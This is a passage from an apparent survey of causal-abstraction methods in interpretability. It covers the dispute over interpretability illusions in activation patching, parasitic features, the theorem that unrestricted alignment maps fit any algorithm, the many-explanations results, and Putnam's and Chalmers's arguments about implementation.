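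Networks can store a variable along a direction that matches no single neuron, so researchers have to search other directions too. What they find depends on the directions in which earlier layers make states vary from input to input, and on which directions affect the output through the later weights. Nothing in training forces the varying directions to be orthogonal to the ones that later weights ignore, so part of the variation that inputs cause will normally lie in ignored directions. Someone who wants to understand the computation should study the variation that inputs cause, including that part.

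The nullspace of W_out takes up three quarters of the dimensions of an MLP block's hidden layer, so we should expect even a random direction to have about 87 per cent of its length in the nullspace. Whole-state patching also copies the part of the state that W_out ignores, and nobody distrusts it for that reason.

### Splitting the effect of a patch

Wu and colleagues make the point precise by splitting a patch's effect in two. Write the patched direction as v = v_n + v_r, where v_n lies in the nullspace of W_out and v_r in its rowspace, and let Δ be the source state minus the base state. The patch adds (Δ·v)v to the hidden state. Since W_out v_n = 0, the output of the block changes by

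(Δ·v) W_out v = (Δ·v_n) W_out v_r + (Δ·v_r) W_out v_r.

Both terms push the output in the same direction, W_out v_r. The size of the first push depends on how the inputs differ in a component that W_out maps to zero, and the size of the second depends on how they differ in a component that affects the output.

The rowspace test patches only v_r. If v_r keeps its length, this produces only the second term, so the test removes the first term, which Wu and colleagues call the illusion effect. They interpret Makelov and colleagues as calling a direction illusory if patching it changes the output as intended but loses most of its effect without the first term.

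### A faithful direction that seems to fail

They apply this criterion to the toy network of the previous section, which turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and multiplies it by the output weights (0, 2, 1). Makelov and colleagues treat the third neuron, the direction (0, 0, 1), as the one that carries the signal. The rowspace here is the line through (0, 2, 1), and projecting the third neuron onto it gives

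v_r = (0, 0.4, 0.2) and v_n = (0, −0.4, 0.8).

With the base input 1 and the source input 5, Δ is (4, 0, 4). Patching the third neuron raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5. The projection of Δ onto v_r is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and moving one step along v_r changes the output by 2 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 1, so patching along v_r raises the output by only 0.8, to 1.8. The direction that both sides consider faithful keeps only 20 per cent of its effect, so by this criterion it is an illusion.

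In an even stronger example, every hidden state that an input produces lies along (1, 0, 1)/√2, so patching that direction copies the entire hidden state. Reducing the direction to its rowspace part in the same way leaves only 10 per cent of the patch's effect.

### What rescaling changes

These figures are low because v_r is too short. The patching formula assumes a vector of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of √0.2, or about 0.45. A shorter vector reduces both the projection onto it and the step along it, so the effect is multiplied by the square of the length, 0.2, which is exactly the share that remained.

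The rowspace part, rescaled to length 1, is (0, 2, 1)/√5. The projection of Δ on it is 4/√5, and a step of length 1 along it changes the output by 5/√5 = √5. Their product is 4, which is the full effect. The same calculation for the illusory direction starts from the rowspace part (√2/5)(0, 2, 1), which has a squared length of 0.4.

| Patched direction | Output, full direction | Output, rowspace part unscaled | Output, rowspace part rescaled |
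|---|---|---|---|
| Third neuron, (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 (20% of the effect) | 5 |
| "Illusory", (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 (40%) | 5 |
| All ordinary variation, (1, 0, 1)/√2 | 5 | 1.4 (10%) | 5 |

Makelov and colleagues define their test as patching the subspace that v_r spans. A subspace doesn't depend on the length of the vector that spans it, so rescaling v_r is the right reading of the test. Wu and colleagues note in a footnote that the original code normalises both v_n and v_r, but they state that this would make the illusion effect even larger. Normalising actually reduces the patch's loss from 80 per cent to zero. The footnote may refer to the first term of their formula, which does grow, from 0.8 to 2 times the difference between the inputs, when both parts are scaled up to length 1. But the rescaled parts no longer add up to v, so the term no longer measures what the patch loses.

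The counterexample thus doesn't refute the test that Makelov and colleagues ran. But in the toy network, that test can't show which direction the network uses, because the illusory direction also passes it. The network has a single output, so its rowspace is one line, and every direction that affects the output has the same rescaled rowspace part. Patching that part always has the same effect as copying the whole hidden state. Dropping the rescaling doesn't help, because the result then depends only on the angle between v and the output weights, and the illusory direction scores better than the faithful one.

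The test is more informative in GPT-2 Small, where W_out has 768 outputs and different directions have different rowspace parts. Suppose v points along the difference between the source and base states. Then Δ·v_r equals the length of Δ times the squared length of v_r. Rescaling divides this by the squared length of v_r, so the rescaled patch changes the block's output exactly as much as the original patch did, however much of v lies in the nullspace. A large nullspace part therefore won't by itself make a direction fail the test, and Wu and colleagues are right that a faithful direction can have one.

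A direction fails if the two states differ too little along its readable part, as they did for the MLP direction. The failure is good evidence about where that patch's effect came from, but it can't show whether a patch that relies on ignored variation has found something real.

### A rotation that makes the illusory direction natural

The neurons of the toy network are only one way to describe its hidden layer. Wu and colleagues rotate the layer so that the first axis is the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the second is (−1, 1, 0)/√2 and the third is still the third neuron. In these coordinates, an input x gives the hidden state (x/√2, −x/√2, x), and the output weights become (√2, √2, 1). The network now computes

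x − x + x = x.

Patching the first coordinate from an input x′ gives x′ − x + x = x′, and patching the third gives x − x + x′ = x′, so either coordinate can serve as the variable that holds the input. Wu and colleagues call this multiple abstraction, because more than one assignment of variables to parts of the network correctly predicts the output. They don't regard it as a defect, because the theory of causal abstraction is meant to determine whether two systems behave alike under a given set of interventions, not to single out one internal structure.

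More interventions can sometimes distinguish between the candidate explanations. Patching the second coordinate from 5 into 1 gives 1 − 5 + 1 = −3, while patching the second neuron in the original description changes nothing. An explanation that assigns a role to every coordinate therefore makes more predictions than one that mentions only the first. Wu and colleagues still expect complex networks to have several fully correct abstractions, especially when the simple model has few variables. The next section explains how *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) makes this problem more general.

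Makelov and colleagues had found a rotation that goes further. They also take (1, 1, 0)/√2 as the first axis, but choose (−1, 1, −2)/√6 and (−1, 1, 1)/√3 as the other two. The hidden state for x is then (x/√2, −3x/√6, 0), with output weights (√2, 0, √3). The first coordinate carries the input to the output. The second is disconnected, since it varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the third is dormant, since it could affect the output but is always 0. The third neuron of the original network, the supposedly faithful one, is now a mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions. As Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, whether a direction in this network is "illusory" depends on the choice of coordinates.

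### Components as boundaries

They deny that the same holds for GPT-2 Small, because such a rotation there would have to mix the hidden activations of an MLP block with the residual stream that bypasses it. In the toy network, the result of the rowspace test depends on such boundaries. Suppose the first two neurons form one component and the third is a separate path around it. The component's output weights are then (0, 2), so its nullspace is the first neuron and its rowspace is the second. The rowspace part of the illusory direction is the second neuron, which is 0 for both inputs, so patching it has no effect at any scale. Copying the component's whole state has no effect either. The third neuron passes both tests. With this boundary, the rowspace test gives the result that Makelov and colleagues want.

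Makelov and colleagues defend such boundaries on the grounds that attention heads and MLP blocks tend to do different work. The architecture provides another reason. W_out multiplies only the hidden activations of its own block, and the nonlinear function before it acts on each hidden neuron separately. No single operation in the network takes as input a vector that combines some of these activations with coordinates of the residual stream. In the toy network, by contrast, all three neurons feed the same sum.

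However, boundaries don't settle the whole dispute. Inside the two-neuron component, one can still say that the illusory direction contributes x and the direction orthogonal to it contributes −x. Makelov and colleagues considered this description, with its two cancelling subspaces, and found it less plausible. So both sides describe the component in the same way but disagree about whether x − x is part of the computation.

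Accepting x − x as structure would also mean accepting structure that involves quantities irrelevant to the output. This is hard to see in the toy network, where the disconnected neuron carries the same quantity as the output. Suppose it carries an irrelevant quantity z instead, so that the hidden state is (z, 0, x) and the output is still x. In the rotated coordinates, the network computes z − z + x. Patching the illusory direction from an input with z′ changes the output by z′ − z, as if the network used z. By the reply's reasoning, this would also be a discovery about the network, and one could make a similar discovery for any quantity that the state happens to record.

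### Features that need no nullspace

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility in trained models. It calls a feature parasitic if a patch takes the difference between inputs from one direction and uses it to push the state along another, although the model itself doesn't connect the two. The first direction may carry information that the model uses for something else, and the second may be active in ordinary runs, so neither has to lie in a nullspace or be dormant. The reply's argument about nullspaces therefore doesn't apply to such features.

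Their clearest example is a rule that no competent model of English should follow: a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one. They searched for it in the residual stream of Pythia-1B, at the last token of the subject. Their alignment map was slightly more flexible than the one in DAS. After rotating the state, it could stretch and skew two of the coordinates, so a patch could read a difference along one direction and write it along another. The learned patch strongly controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. They then moved states to points across the two-dimensional plane and recorded how the output changed. The subject's gender separated the inputs along one diagonal, while the verb changed along the other. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions were not orthogonal, and the inputs already lay in the regions that produce their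 outputs.

In the second example, the hypothesis is plausible and appears in an established benchmark. It is that a model doing two-digit addition has a variable for carrying the one. Using the same kind of map, the researchers found such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B. But when they removed the two dimensions involved, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, and removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1. As they acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the model never uses those dimensions, because a model can compensate for damage.

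Plain rotations, the maps that DAS uses, had some effect in the agreement task but didn't align the features consistently, and earlier work had failed to find the carry variable with them. These experiments are so far less damaging to standard DAS than to more flexible versions, although Sutter and colleagues prove that parasitic features can also arise with rotations under stricter conditions. The experiments do show that "the network really has these directions" is too weak a defence, because Pythia represents gender and controls the number of verbs, but doesn't use gender to control number.

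### Objections to the experiments

Wu and colleagues also doubt that the original experiments found much to explain. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, while the model solved 91.6 per cent of the sentences. In their own study of Alpaca, a larger language model, DAS had reached an IIA of about 85 per cent even in demanding tests on new kinds of input. They interpret the 4.2 per cent result as a failure to find any relevant structure. On this view, a careful user of DAS would have rejected the MLP direction, so no illusion would have arisen.

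Makelov and colleagues prefer to judge a single component by the relative drop in the logit difference (FLDD), but Wu and colleagues reply that this measure can mislead. Suppose a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the wrong one 0.495. A patch that lowers the right name's probability to 0.5025 halves the logit difference, from about 0.02 to 0.01. The FLDD is then 50 per cent, even though the model behaves as before.

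The arithmetic is correct, but GPT-2 Small's probabilities for the two names are rarely that close on these sentences. Its average logit difference of 3.3 corresponds to a probability of about 96 per cent for the right name, counting only the two names. Reducing that difference by 46.7 per cent would lower the probability to about 85 per cent and make the wrong name four times as likely. That is a substantial effect for one direction in one component, even if the right name is still more likely. The example is a good reason to report the original logit difference along with the FLDD.

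Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence that the readable part of the MLP direction is dormant, which came partly from how little activations vary along it. They point out that activations can correlate strongly with a concept and still have little effect on the output, so correlations can't establish a causal claim. This is true, but dormancy is partly a claim about variation, and measuring variation is the right way to check that part. The evidence for the causal claim comes from patching the rowspace part and patching the whole state.

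The experiments on facts are easier to criticise. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues say they would never endorse this design, because a direction fitted to the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum probably won't work for other landmarks. The design also tests a trivial hypothesis, that some part of the model holds the answer and passes it on, which is true of any model that gives an answer.

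Both criticisms rule out reading these directions as general features for location, but the problem remains, because the trivial hypothesis is true somewhere in the model but needn't be true of this MLP block. DAS found directions there that changed the answers, although copying the block's whole state barely changed them. The IOI experiment, which used new test sentences, also avoids the main flaw.

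### Where the reply finds the position signal

Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search. They trained single directions on 200 pairs of prompts built from two sentence templates, tested them on a third template, and compared seven places in each layer of GPT-2 Small. At the last token after layer 8, IIA was about 70 per cent for the residual stream and about 4 per cent for the MLP activations. Makelov and colleagues reported similar figures, so the two groups agree on the measurements.

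The signal mostly enters through attention. In layer 8, IIA was about 11 per cent for the incoming residual stream, 48 per cent for the output of the attention heads and 69 per cent for the outgoing stream. Earlier tokens carried almost none of the signal. A direction spanning all 16 tokens before the last one reached an IIA of only 3 per cent at layer 7.

The inputs and outputs of the MLP blocks stayed at 0 per cent in every layer, but the hidden activations of the block in layer 8 scored about 4 per cent. A hidden patch that relied on the nullspace of W_out would produce such a gap, because variation in the nullspace never reaches the block's output. The gap is small, though, so it only weakly supports Makelov and colleagues.

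The results for single attention heads are more relevant to the dispute over measures. No head in layer 8 scored above 0 per cent by itself. Heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as S-Inhibition Heads, mattered most when Wu and colleagues left out one head at a time, but the two together scored below 20 per cent. Only a direction across all the heads came close to the full score. Wu and colleagues conclude that the signal is more distributed than the original circuit suggests. Layer 9 showed a similar pattern. Head 9 contributed most to retrieving the correct name but scored 0 per cent by itself, and it took up to 11 heads to reach the best score.

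These findings support their general case for searching beyond single components but weaken their first objection. If heads 6 and 10 take part in the mechanism and each scores 0 per cent, then a score of 4 per cent can't rule out an MLP block. IIA counts only changed answers, so it will miss many partial contributions. The whole-state patch is better evidence against the MLP block.

A score of 70 per cent also doesn't show which cases the explanation gets wrong. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geiger and Thomas Icard, proposes using the results for individual pairs of inputs instead of treating IIA as a single global score. The method divides the inputs into those where an interpretation works well and those where it doesn't, then looks for what distinguishes the two groups. A defender of DAS can then make a more modest claim, that a subspace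 implements a variable on certain inputs.

### Whether there is one true causal description

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) offers more philosophical support. A causal model predicts what will happen if someone intervenes on one of its variables, but people perform actions, so we need a rule for which actions count as which interventions. In the paper's example, Sofia is sure that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. She accepts an action as the right intervention only if the result matches her prediction.

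Under such a rule, no experiment can prove Sofia wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues show that every model that fits the undisturbed data passes all tests. They also prove that four requirements that each seem reasonable together imply this circular rule, so a causal model is testable only if at least one of them is dropped. Whether a representation counts as causal therefore depends on the rule and on the set of interventions, and there is no unique causal representation. They argue that causal abstraction also needs an explicit rule of this kind.

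This helps Wu and colleagues against anyone who assumes that one set of coordinates must be the true one. "The patch replaced the input held in the first coordinate" and "the patch set two neurons to values that no input gives them" both correctly describe the same change in the toy network. Even patching the third neuron produces a state, (1, 0, 5), that no input would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* finds such departures from a network's natural states with many methods, and a later section discusses how much they matter.

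The same argument is also a warning for users of DAS. DAS searches many possible patches and keeps the one whose results match the hypothesis, much as Sofia accepts only the actions that confirm her model. Testing the learned direction on new inputs makes the procedure less circular, because the direction is then fixed and its predictions can fail. But if a patch works through a route the network doesn't otherwise use, it will work the same way on new inputs of the same kind, so testing on them can't reveal the problem.

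Wu and colleagues say that well-supported examples of the effect would be interesting evidence of latent causal structure. Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest a way to test such a claim. They found that learned patches change the output at places where patching the whole state has no significant effect, and they ask, but do not answer, whether any input could open the same routes without a patch. The routes would be latent in the network, as the reply holds, if some input could open them, and a product of the intervention if none could.

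## The case that without limits on the mapping any structure can be found

Both sides of the dispute over the MLP direction use rotations to look for variables, and the experiments on parasitic features used maps that are only slightly more flexible. But the definition of causal abstraction sets no limit on how complicated the alignment map can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by four of the researchers who later described parasitic features, shows that without such a limit, and under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task counts as a correct description of any network that performs the task. A perfect match would then reveal nothing about how a network works, because every network that performs the task would match.

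### The theorem and its five assumptions

The theorem covers the usual kind of intervention, in which every value copied into a run comes from another run of the same network. Patches work as in DAS, except that any function with an inverse may take the place of the rotation. In each layer, this function translates the neurons' activations into an equal number of new coordinates, and each variable of the algorithm gets coordinates of its own. The paper calls an algorithm that passes every such test an input-restricted distributed abstraction of the network, and proves that every algorithm is one if five assumptions hold:

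1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same state. The researchers prove that this holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, provided that the numbers have unlimited precision.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some state of the layer makes the network prefer that answer to all others. Language models could violate this in principle, but in practice they seem able to produce all their tokens.
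4. The network can match the algorithm's order of computation. It needs a separate neuron for each variable, in layers that respect the order in which the algorithm computes them, and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The first four should hold for most language models and most algorithms anyone would propose, and none of them is about what the network has learned.

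### How the map does the computing

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. It starts with the states that inputs produce and gives them new coordinates so that any single coordinate identifies the whole state. This is possible because inputs produce only countably many states, while a coordinate can take any real value. Since no layer loses information, each coordinate also identifies the input, and therefore the value of every variable that the algorithm computes from it.

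A patched state combines one coordinate from the source with the others from the base. No input produces that combination, so the network state it translates back to is still unconstrained. The combination identifies both inputs, which determine the answer the algorithm would give after the exchange. The map sends the combination to a state from which the network gives this answer. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. Slightly different states give the same answer, so each combination can have its own state and the map remains invertible.

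For example, a small network can compute "p and q" by storing p and q as 0 or 1 in two hidden neurons and outputting true if their sum exceeds 1.5. Suppose the hypothesis is that it instead first computes V, which is true if p and q are equal, and then outputs true if V and p are both true. This method gives the right answer for all four inputs, but the network never compares p with q.

Number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and let the map send the hidden state of input n to the new coordinates (n, n). The first coordinate represents V, so V is true if that coordinate is 1 or 4. Patching V from source s into base b gives (s, b). Whoever builds the map runs the algorithm by hand for each such pair and picks an unused hidden state with a suitable sum:

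| Base | Source | Patched coordinates | V from source | p from base | Algorithm's answer | Hidden state chosen | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 3) | true | 1 | true | (2, 1) | 3 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 4) | false | 1 | false | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 2) | true | 0 | false | (−2, 0) | −2 |

Repeating the same procedure for the other nine pairs of different inputs gives perfect interchange intervention accuracy on all 16 pairings. Another algorithm for "p and q" would need a different table but no change to the network, which only turns the chosen state into an answer.

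A rotation couldn't achieve this. In the first row, patching along any single direction raises the sum from 1 to at most about 1.21, which is below the threshold. Patching both dimensions copies the whole source state, and the network outputs false for that state.

### Near-perfect scores in untrained networks

A proof that such maps exist doesn't show that anyone can find them by training, so the researchers repeated earlier DAS experiments with three classes of map. The first is the identity map, which leaves the neurons as they are, so the researchers search only for suitable groups of neurons. The second is orthogonal matrices, which are essentially the rotations used in DAS. The third and most flexible class is reversible residual networks, neural networks in which every layer has an exact inverse. Adding layers or widening them makes these maps more powerful.

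For hierarchical equality, the researchers used a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons and represented each of the four objects as a vector of four numbers. They trained each map on 1.28 million interventions and tested it on 10,000 new ones. With rotations, the scores for the two equalities followed the familiar pattern and fell sharply in the third layer. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, the scores were almost perfect in every layer. A researcher using the flexible map would therefore have lost the evidence about where the network merges the two equalities into an answer. The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80 per cent in networks with random weights.

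The second task was IOI, in which the model has to choose between two names. It was tested on four Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The hypothetical algorithm has one intermediate variable, recording whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The researchers patched half of the new coordinates in the middle layer. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn this task, but with a reversible network as the map, IIA was close to 100 per cent for untrained models of all four sizes.

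The two smallest models can't do the task even after full training. The search could also align the algorithm with them, but the scores were lower than before training. The researchers suggest that these models' states become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the necessary information harder to reach. Whatever the reason, scores that fall with training can't be measuring what the models have learned.

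The model with 410 million parameters begins to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, and so did a four-layer map, apart from a dip at step 1,000. But maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only as training proceeded. The linear map came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly in parallel with the model's accuracy.

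The researchers find it intuitive to conclude from this that the model learned a linear representation of the variable, but they say they can't justify that conclusion formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map itself may have learned part of the task.

The results mostly held for five more versions of this model, each trained from a different random starting point. One never learned the task. In another, the search failed even with a complex map, which the researchers attribute to poor training of the map.

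### Untrained networks and the fifth assumption

An untrained network doesn't solve the task, so it violates the fifth assumption and the theorem doesn't cover it. The perfect scores are possible because the proof needs this assumption only for runs without an exchange. In those runs the map and its inverse cancel out, so the network's own answer has to agree with the algorithm's. IIA leaves these runs out. In the hierarchical equality experiments, for example, every training and test case involved exchanging at least one variable.

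The IOI algorithm therefore isn't an abstraction of an untrained Pythia model under the full definition, because their outputs differ even without interventions. These models are a counterexample to the common practice of treating a high IIA as sufficient evidence for an abstraction, though a defender of causal abstraction can fairly say that they don't contradict the theory itself. Checking the network's accuracy without interventions would easily exclude them. But this check can't help to choose between two algorithms for a task that the network does solve, and the theorem applies in full to that case.

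### When learned maps generalise

The map in the proof amounts to an infinite lookup table, and the researchers describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. A map that also works on cases it wasn't trained on could be taken to have found something real. The learned maps did work on new test cases, but in the IOI experiment the new sentences contained names from the training data. When the researchers used one set of names for training and another for testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the reversible network still scored perfectly and the linear map reasonably well. The near-perfect scores on the untrained model therefore seem to depend on the map having learned how particular names appear in the model's states.

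Testing on new names is an improvement, but it isn't enough in general. In hierarchical equality the objects are random vectors, so the test cases already contained new objects, and the untrained networks still scored over 80 per cent. A likely explanation is that the map learned to compare vectors. If a layer preserves the four objects in some form, a sufficiently powerful map can compute which are equal and select a state that gives the right answer. This rule works just as well for new objects, but the map applies it rather than the network.

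Another experiment shows that generalisation does not distinguish between algorithms either. The task is to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)", where a, b and c each represent whether the two objects in a pair are equal. This is equivalent to "b and (a or c)". One algorithm has the intermediate variables "a and b" and "b and c", while the other has b and "a or c". The researchers trained networks to use one algorithm or the other by exchanging activations during training and rewarding the outputs that the chosen algorithm predicts.

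With linear maps, the scores from the second layer on showed which algorithm each network had been trained to use. That algorithm scored almost perfectly, and its rival scored about 0.75 in one network and 0.65 in the other. With reversible networks as maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both networks. All these scores come from new test cases, so a flexible map can generalise well even when it supports an algorithm that the network wasn't trained to use.

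### An algorithm that did not fit

One hypothesis was an odd algorithm for hierarchical equality that stores the first object unchanged and does everything else in a single step. Unlike the others, it had an IIA near 50 per cent with even the most flexible maps, although the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist.

When trained on 1.28 million cases, the map scored at most 0.55 even on those cases, so the problem wasn't only a failure to generalise. It scored above 0.99 on its training cases when there were only 1,000 of them. So the map could memorise a small table but didn't have the capacity for a large one.

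They also checked whether the network discards the identity of the first object, which would violate the second assumption. Among 1.28 million inputs they found no two with the same hidden state, and nine repetitions with other random inputs gave the same result. But the network moves inputs closer together if they agree on both equalities. The smallest distance between two such inputs shrank from 0.085 at the input to about 0.0003 in the third layer, while the smallest distance between inputs with different answers shrank only from 0.17 to 0.09. The information is still there, but in differences so small that the map would have to magnify them enormously.

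The practical conclusion is therefore weaker than the theorem, because a map of limited size can't support every algorithm. When such a map succeeds, it shows that the layer holds certain information in a form the map can use. This is useful to know, but a probe shows roughly the same thing.

### The older debate about probes

Researchers who used probes faced the same problem. A linear probe may miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, but a powerful probe may compute the property it is meant to detect from the input information that the activations preserve. Its accuracy then reflects the probe's abilities more than the network's. If a layer loses no information, a sufficiently powerful probe can recover any property of the input from it.

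Interventions seemed to avoid this problem because they test whether the information affects the output. An unrestricted alignment map removes this advantage. The map extracts the information as a powerful probe would, computes the answer, and produces a state that leads to it. The experiment then confirms only one fact about the network's later layers, that they produce this answer from this state.

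The debate about probes never produced an agreed solution, but some of the proposals could also apply to interventions. In a control task, researchers also train the probe on arbitrary labels, and they distrust a probe that learns these just as well as the real ones. Others report a probe's complexity along with its accuracy, or prefer the probe that gives the shortest overall description of the data. CausalGym, a benchmark from 2024, has already applied control tasks to interventions.

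An untrained network is another useful control. In the IOI experiment with familiar names, the trained and untrained models had nearly the same score with the eight-layer map but considerably different scores with the linear one. The difference between the two models' scores is better evidence about what the model learned than either score alone.

### Many explanations without a flexible map

Limiting the map may still leave more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested this in networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. The maps matched variables only to groups of neurons, without even a rotation.

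Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. In one analysis, they ran every possible part of the network separately and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as "and" and "or". On average, 535.8 assignments of gates were consistent with a circuit's activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

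The other analysis starts with an algorithm, as DAS does. The researchers tried only two algorithms for computing XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched their intermediate steps. Both algorithms had perfect IIA, and the search found 159 different ways to map them onto the network.

When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit analysis and from 8 to 3,700 in the other analysis. These medians exclude networks for which the researchers found no explanation. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

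Such counts probably exaggerate the number of really different explanations, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. More importantly, two different algorithms passed every intervention test in the same network. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out either, and the researchers question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

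It is unclear how these results extend to language models. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. A language model performs many more tasks, which might reduce the number further, but it is also much wider, which might have the opposite effect. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits even though they examined only the last few layers, each with three neurons or fewer.

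They propose stricter criteria for anyone who wants a unique explanation. One requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states, including a causal justification for leaving any component out. IIA normally tests only the components that the hypothesis mentions.

### Where to set the limit

The obvious response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. The theorem doesn't apply to them, and in these experiments they often failed to match a network to an algorithm when a sceptic would want them to fail, for example when the network was untrained or the algorithm was wrong. But a network may store a variable in a form that no linear map can isolate, and researchers who insist on linear maps would then wrongly conclude that the variable is absent. The non-linear representation dilemma is that researchers may miss real structure if they limit the maps, but can find structure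 that isn't there if they don't. The paper offers no general way to balance these risks. It recommends linear maps to researchers who have reason to believe the features they study are linear, and some compromise between accuracy and complexity to everyone else.

How much a linear limit would miss depends on how often networks use non-linear variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols using clearly non-linear representations, but it reports no known example of a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. This gives some support to the linear limit, although researchers who search mostly with linear tools will mostly find linear variables. Neuroscientists have a similar disagreement. They usually relate brain activity to a computational model's features by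 linear regression, but some consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others too restrictive.

A linear map can be too permissive for networks as well, as the parasitic features in Pythia-1B showed. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, some invertible linear map will always produce such a feature. Suppose that inputs with and without some feature lie at least 2δ apart along one direction, and that moving the state far enough along another direction switches the output. A linear map can then take the difference between two inputs along the first direction and move the state k times as far along the second. The patch works if k meets two conditions:

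- k × 2δ is large enough to switch the output whenever the two inputs differ in the feature.
- k times the largest difference between inputs that agree in the feature is too small to switch it.

Such a k exists if inputs with the same value of the feature lie close enough together. Linear maps therefore exclude many false explanations, but not parasitic ones.

Other proposals add requirements to the abstraction itself. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under all corresponding interventions without this showing where the network represents each variable. A constructive abstraction specifies where by dividing the network's variables into separate blocks, one for each variable of the simpler model and one for the rest. The theorem still applies under this requirement, because the map in its proof also gives each variable its own coordinate.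 The requirement excludes that map only if the blocks must consist of the network's own neurons, or if researchers restrict the translation in some other way.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, define a stronger relation they call mechanism-level abstraction. It requires each step of the simpler model, not just the effect of each intervention, to correspond to a definite arrangement of the network's components. In the "p and q" example, some part of the network would have to compute V by comparing p with q, and no part does. But the objection to the original definition applies again if the alignment map itself counts as one of the components. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions satisfy the stronger condition.

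Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, regard alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient. They instead test whether two networks use the same algorithm, without naming it. They create variants of each network by altering components that don't matter for the task, then measure how well a linear transformation converts one network's internal states into another's. If a network is as similar to the other network as to its own variants, they conclude that the two share an algorithm.

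They tested the method on transformers they had built by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six designs sort the list and two count its elements. On a scale where 1 means two networks are indistinguishable by this method, different sorting designs averaged 0.43 with each other, while sorting and counting designs averaged 0.01. On IOI, GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13 with each other, but 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

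The method still faces the dilemma, because it measures similarity with linear transformations. It also requires knowing which components matter for the task, and there were 85 answers to that in the XOR network.

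## What makes a mapping an explanation of a computation

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary object such as a rock carries out every computation of a certain kind, because nothing restricts how we translate its physical states into the states of a machine. He was arguing against the theory that having a mind consists in running the right program. If a rock runs every program, either rocks have minds or the theory is wrong. His critics had to work out which translations count, and researchers who use alignment maps now have to do the same.

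### A rock that runs every program

Putnam's argument is about finite-state automata, abstract machines with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument for automata without inputs, using an object such as a rock between 12:00 and 12:07:

1. Divide the time into seven one-minute intervals. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it.
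2. Let s1 be the set of all total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s7. Since no state recurs, the sets don't overlap.
3. Choose an automaton, for example one that alternates between the states A and B. In seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
4. Define the physical state a as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and b as "s2, s4 or s6". Translate a as A and b as B.

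The rock now goes through abababa, the same sequence as the automaton. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs. Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that a and b are absurdly artificial states, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, makes a similar claim in less detail. He says the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecule movements in it has the same formal structure as the program, and that a big enough wall would run any program. Searle thinks this follows from a deeper problem. A carburettor is defined by its physical effect, but a computer is defined by having states that count as 0s and 1s, and somebody has to assign those symbols. He concedes that a stricter definition, requiring causal relations between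 the program's states, could probably rule out the WordStar example, but he thinks it still wouldn't make computation a fact about the physics of the wall or the brain.

### What Chalmers requires of the mapping

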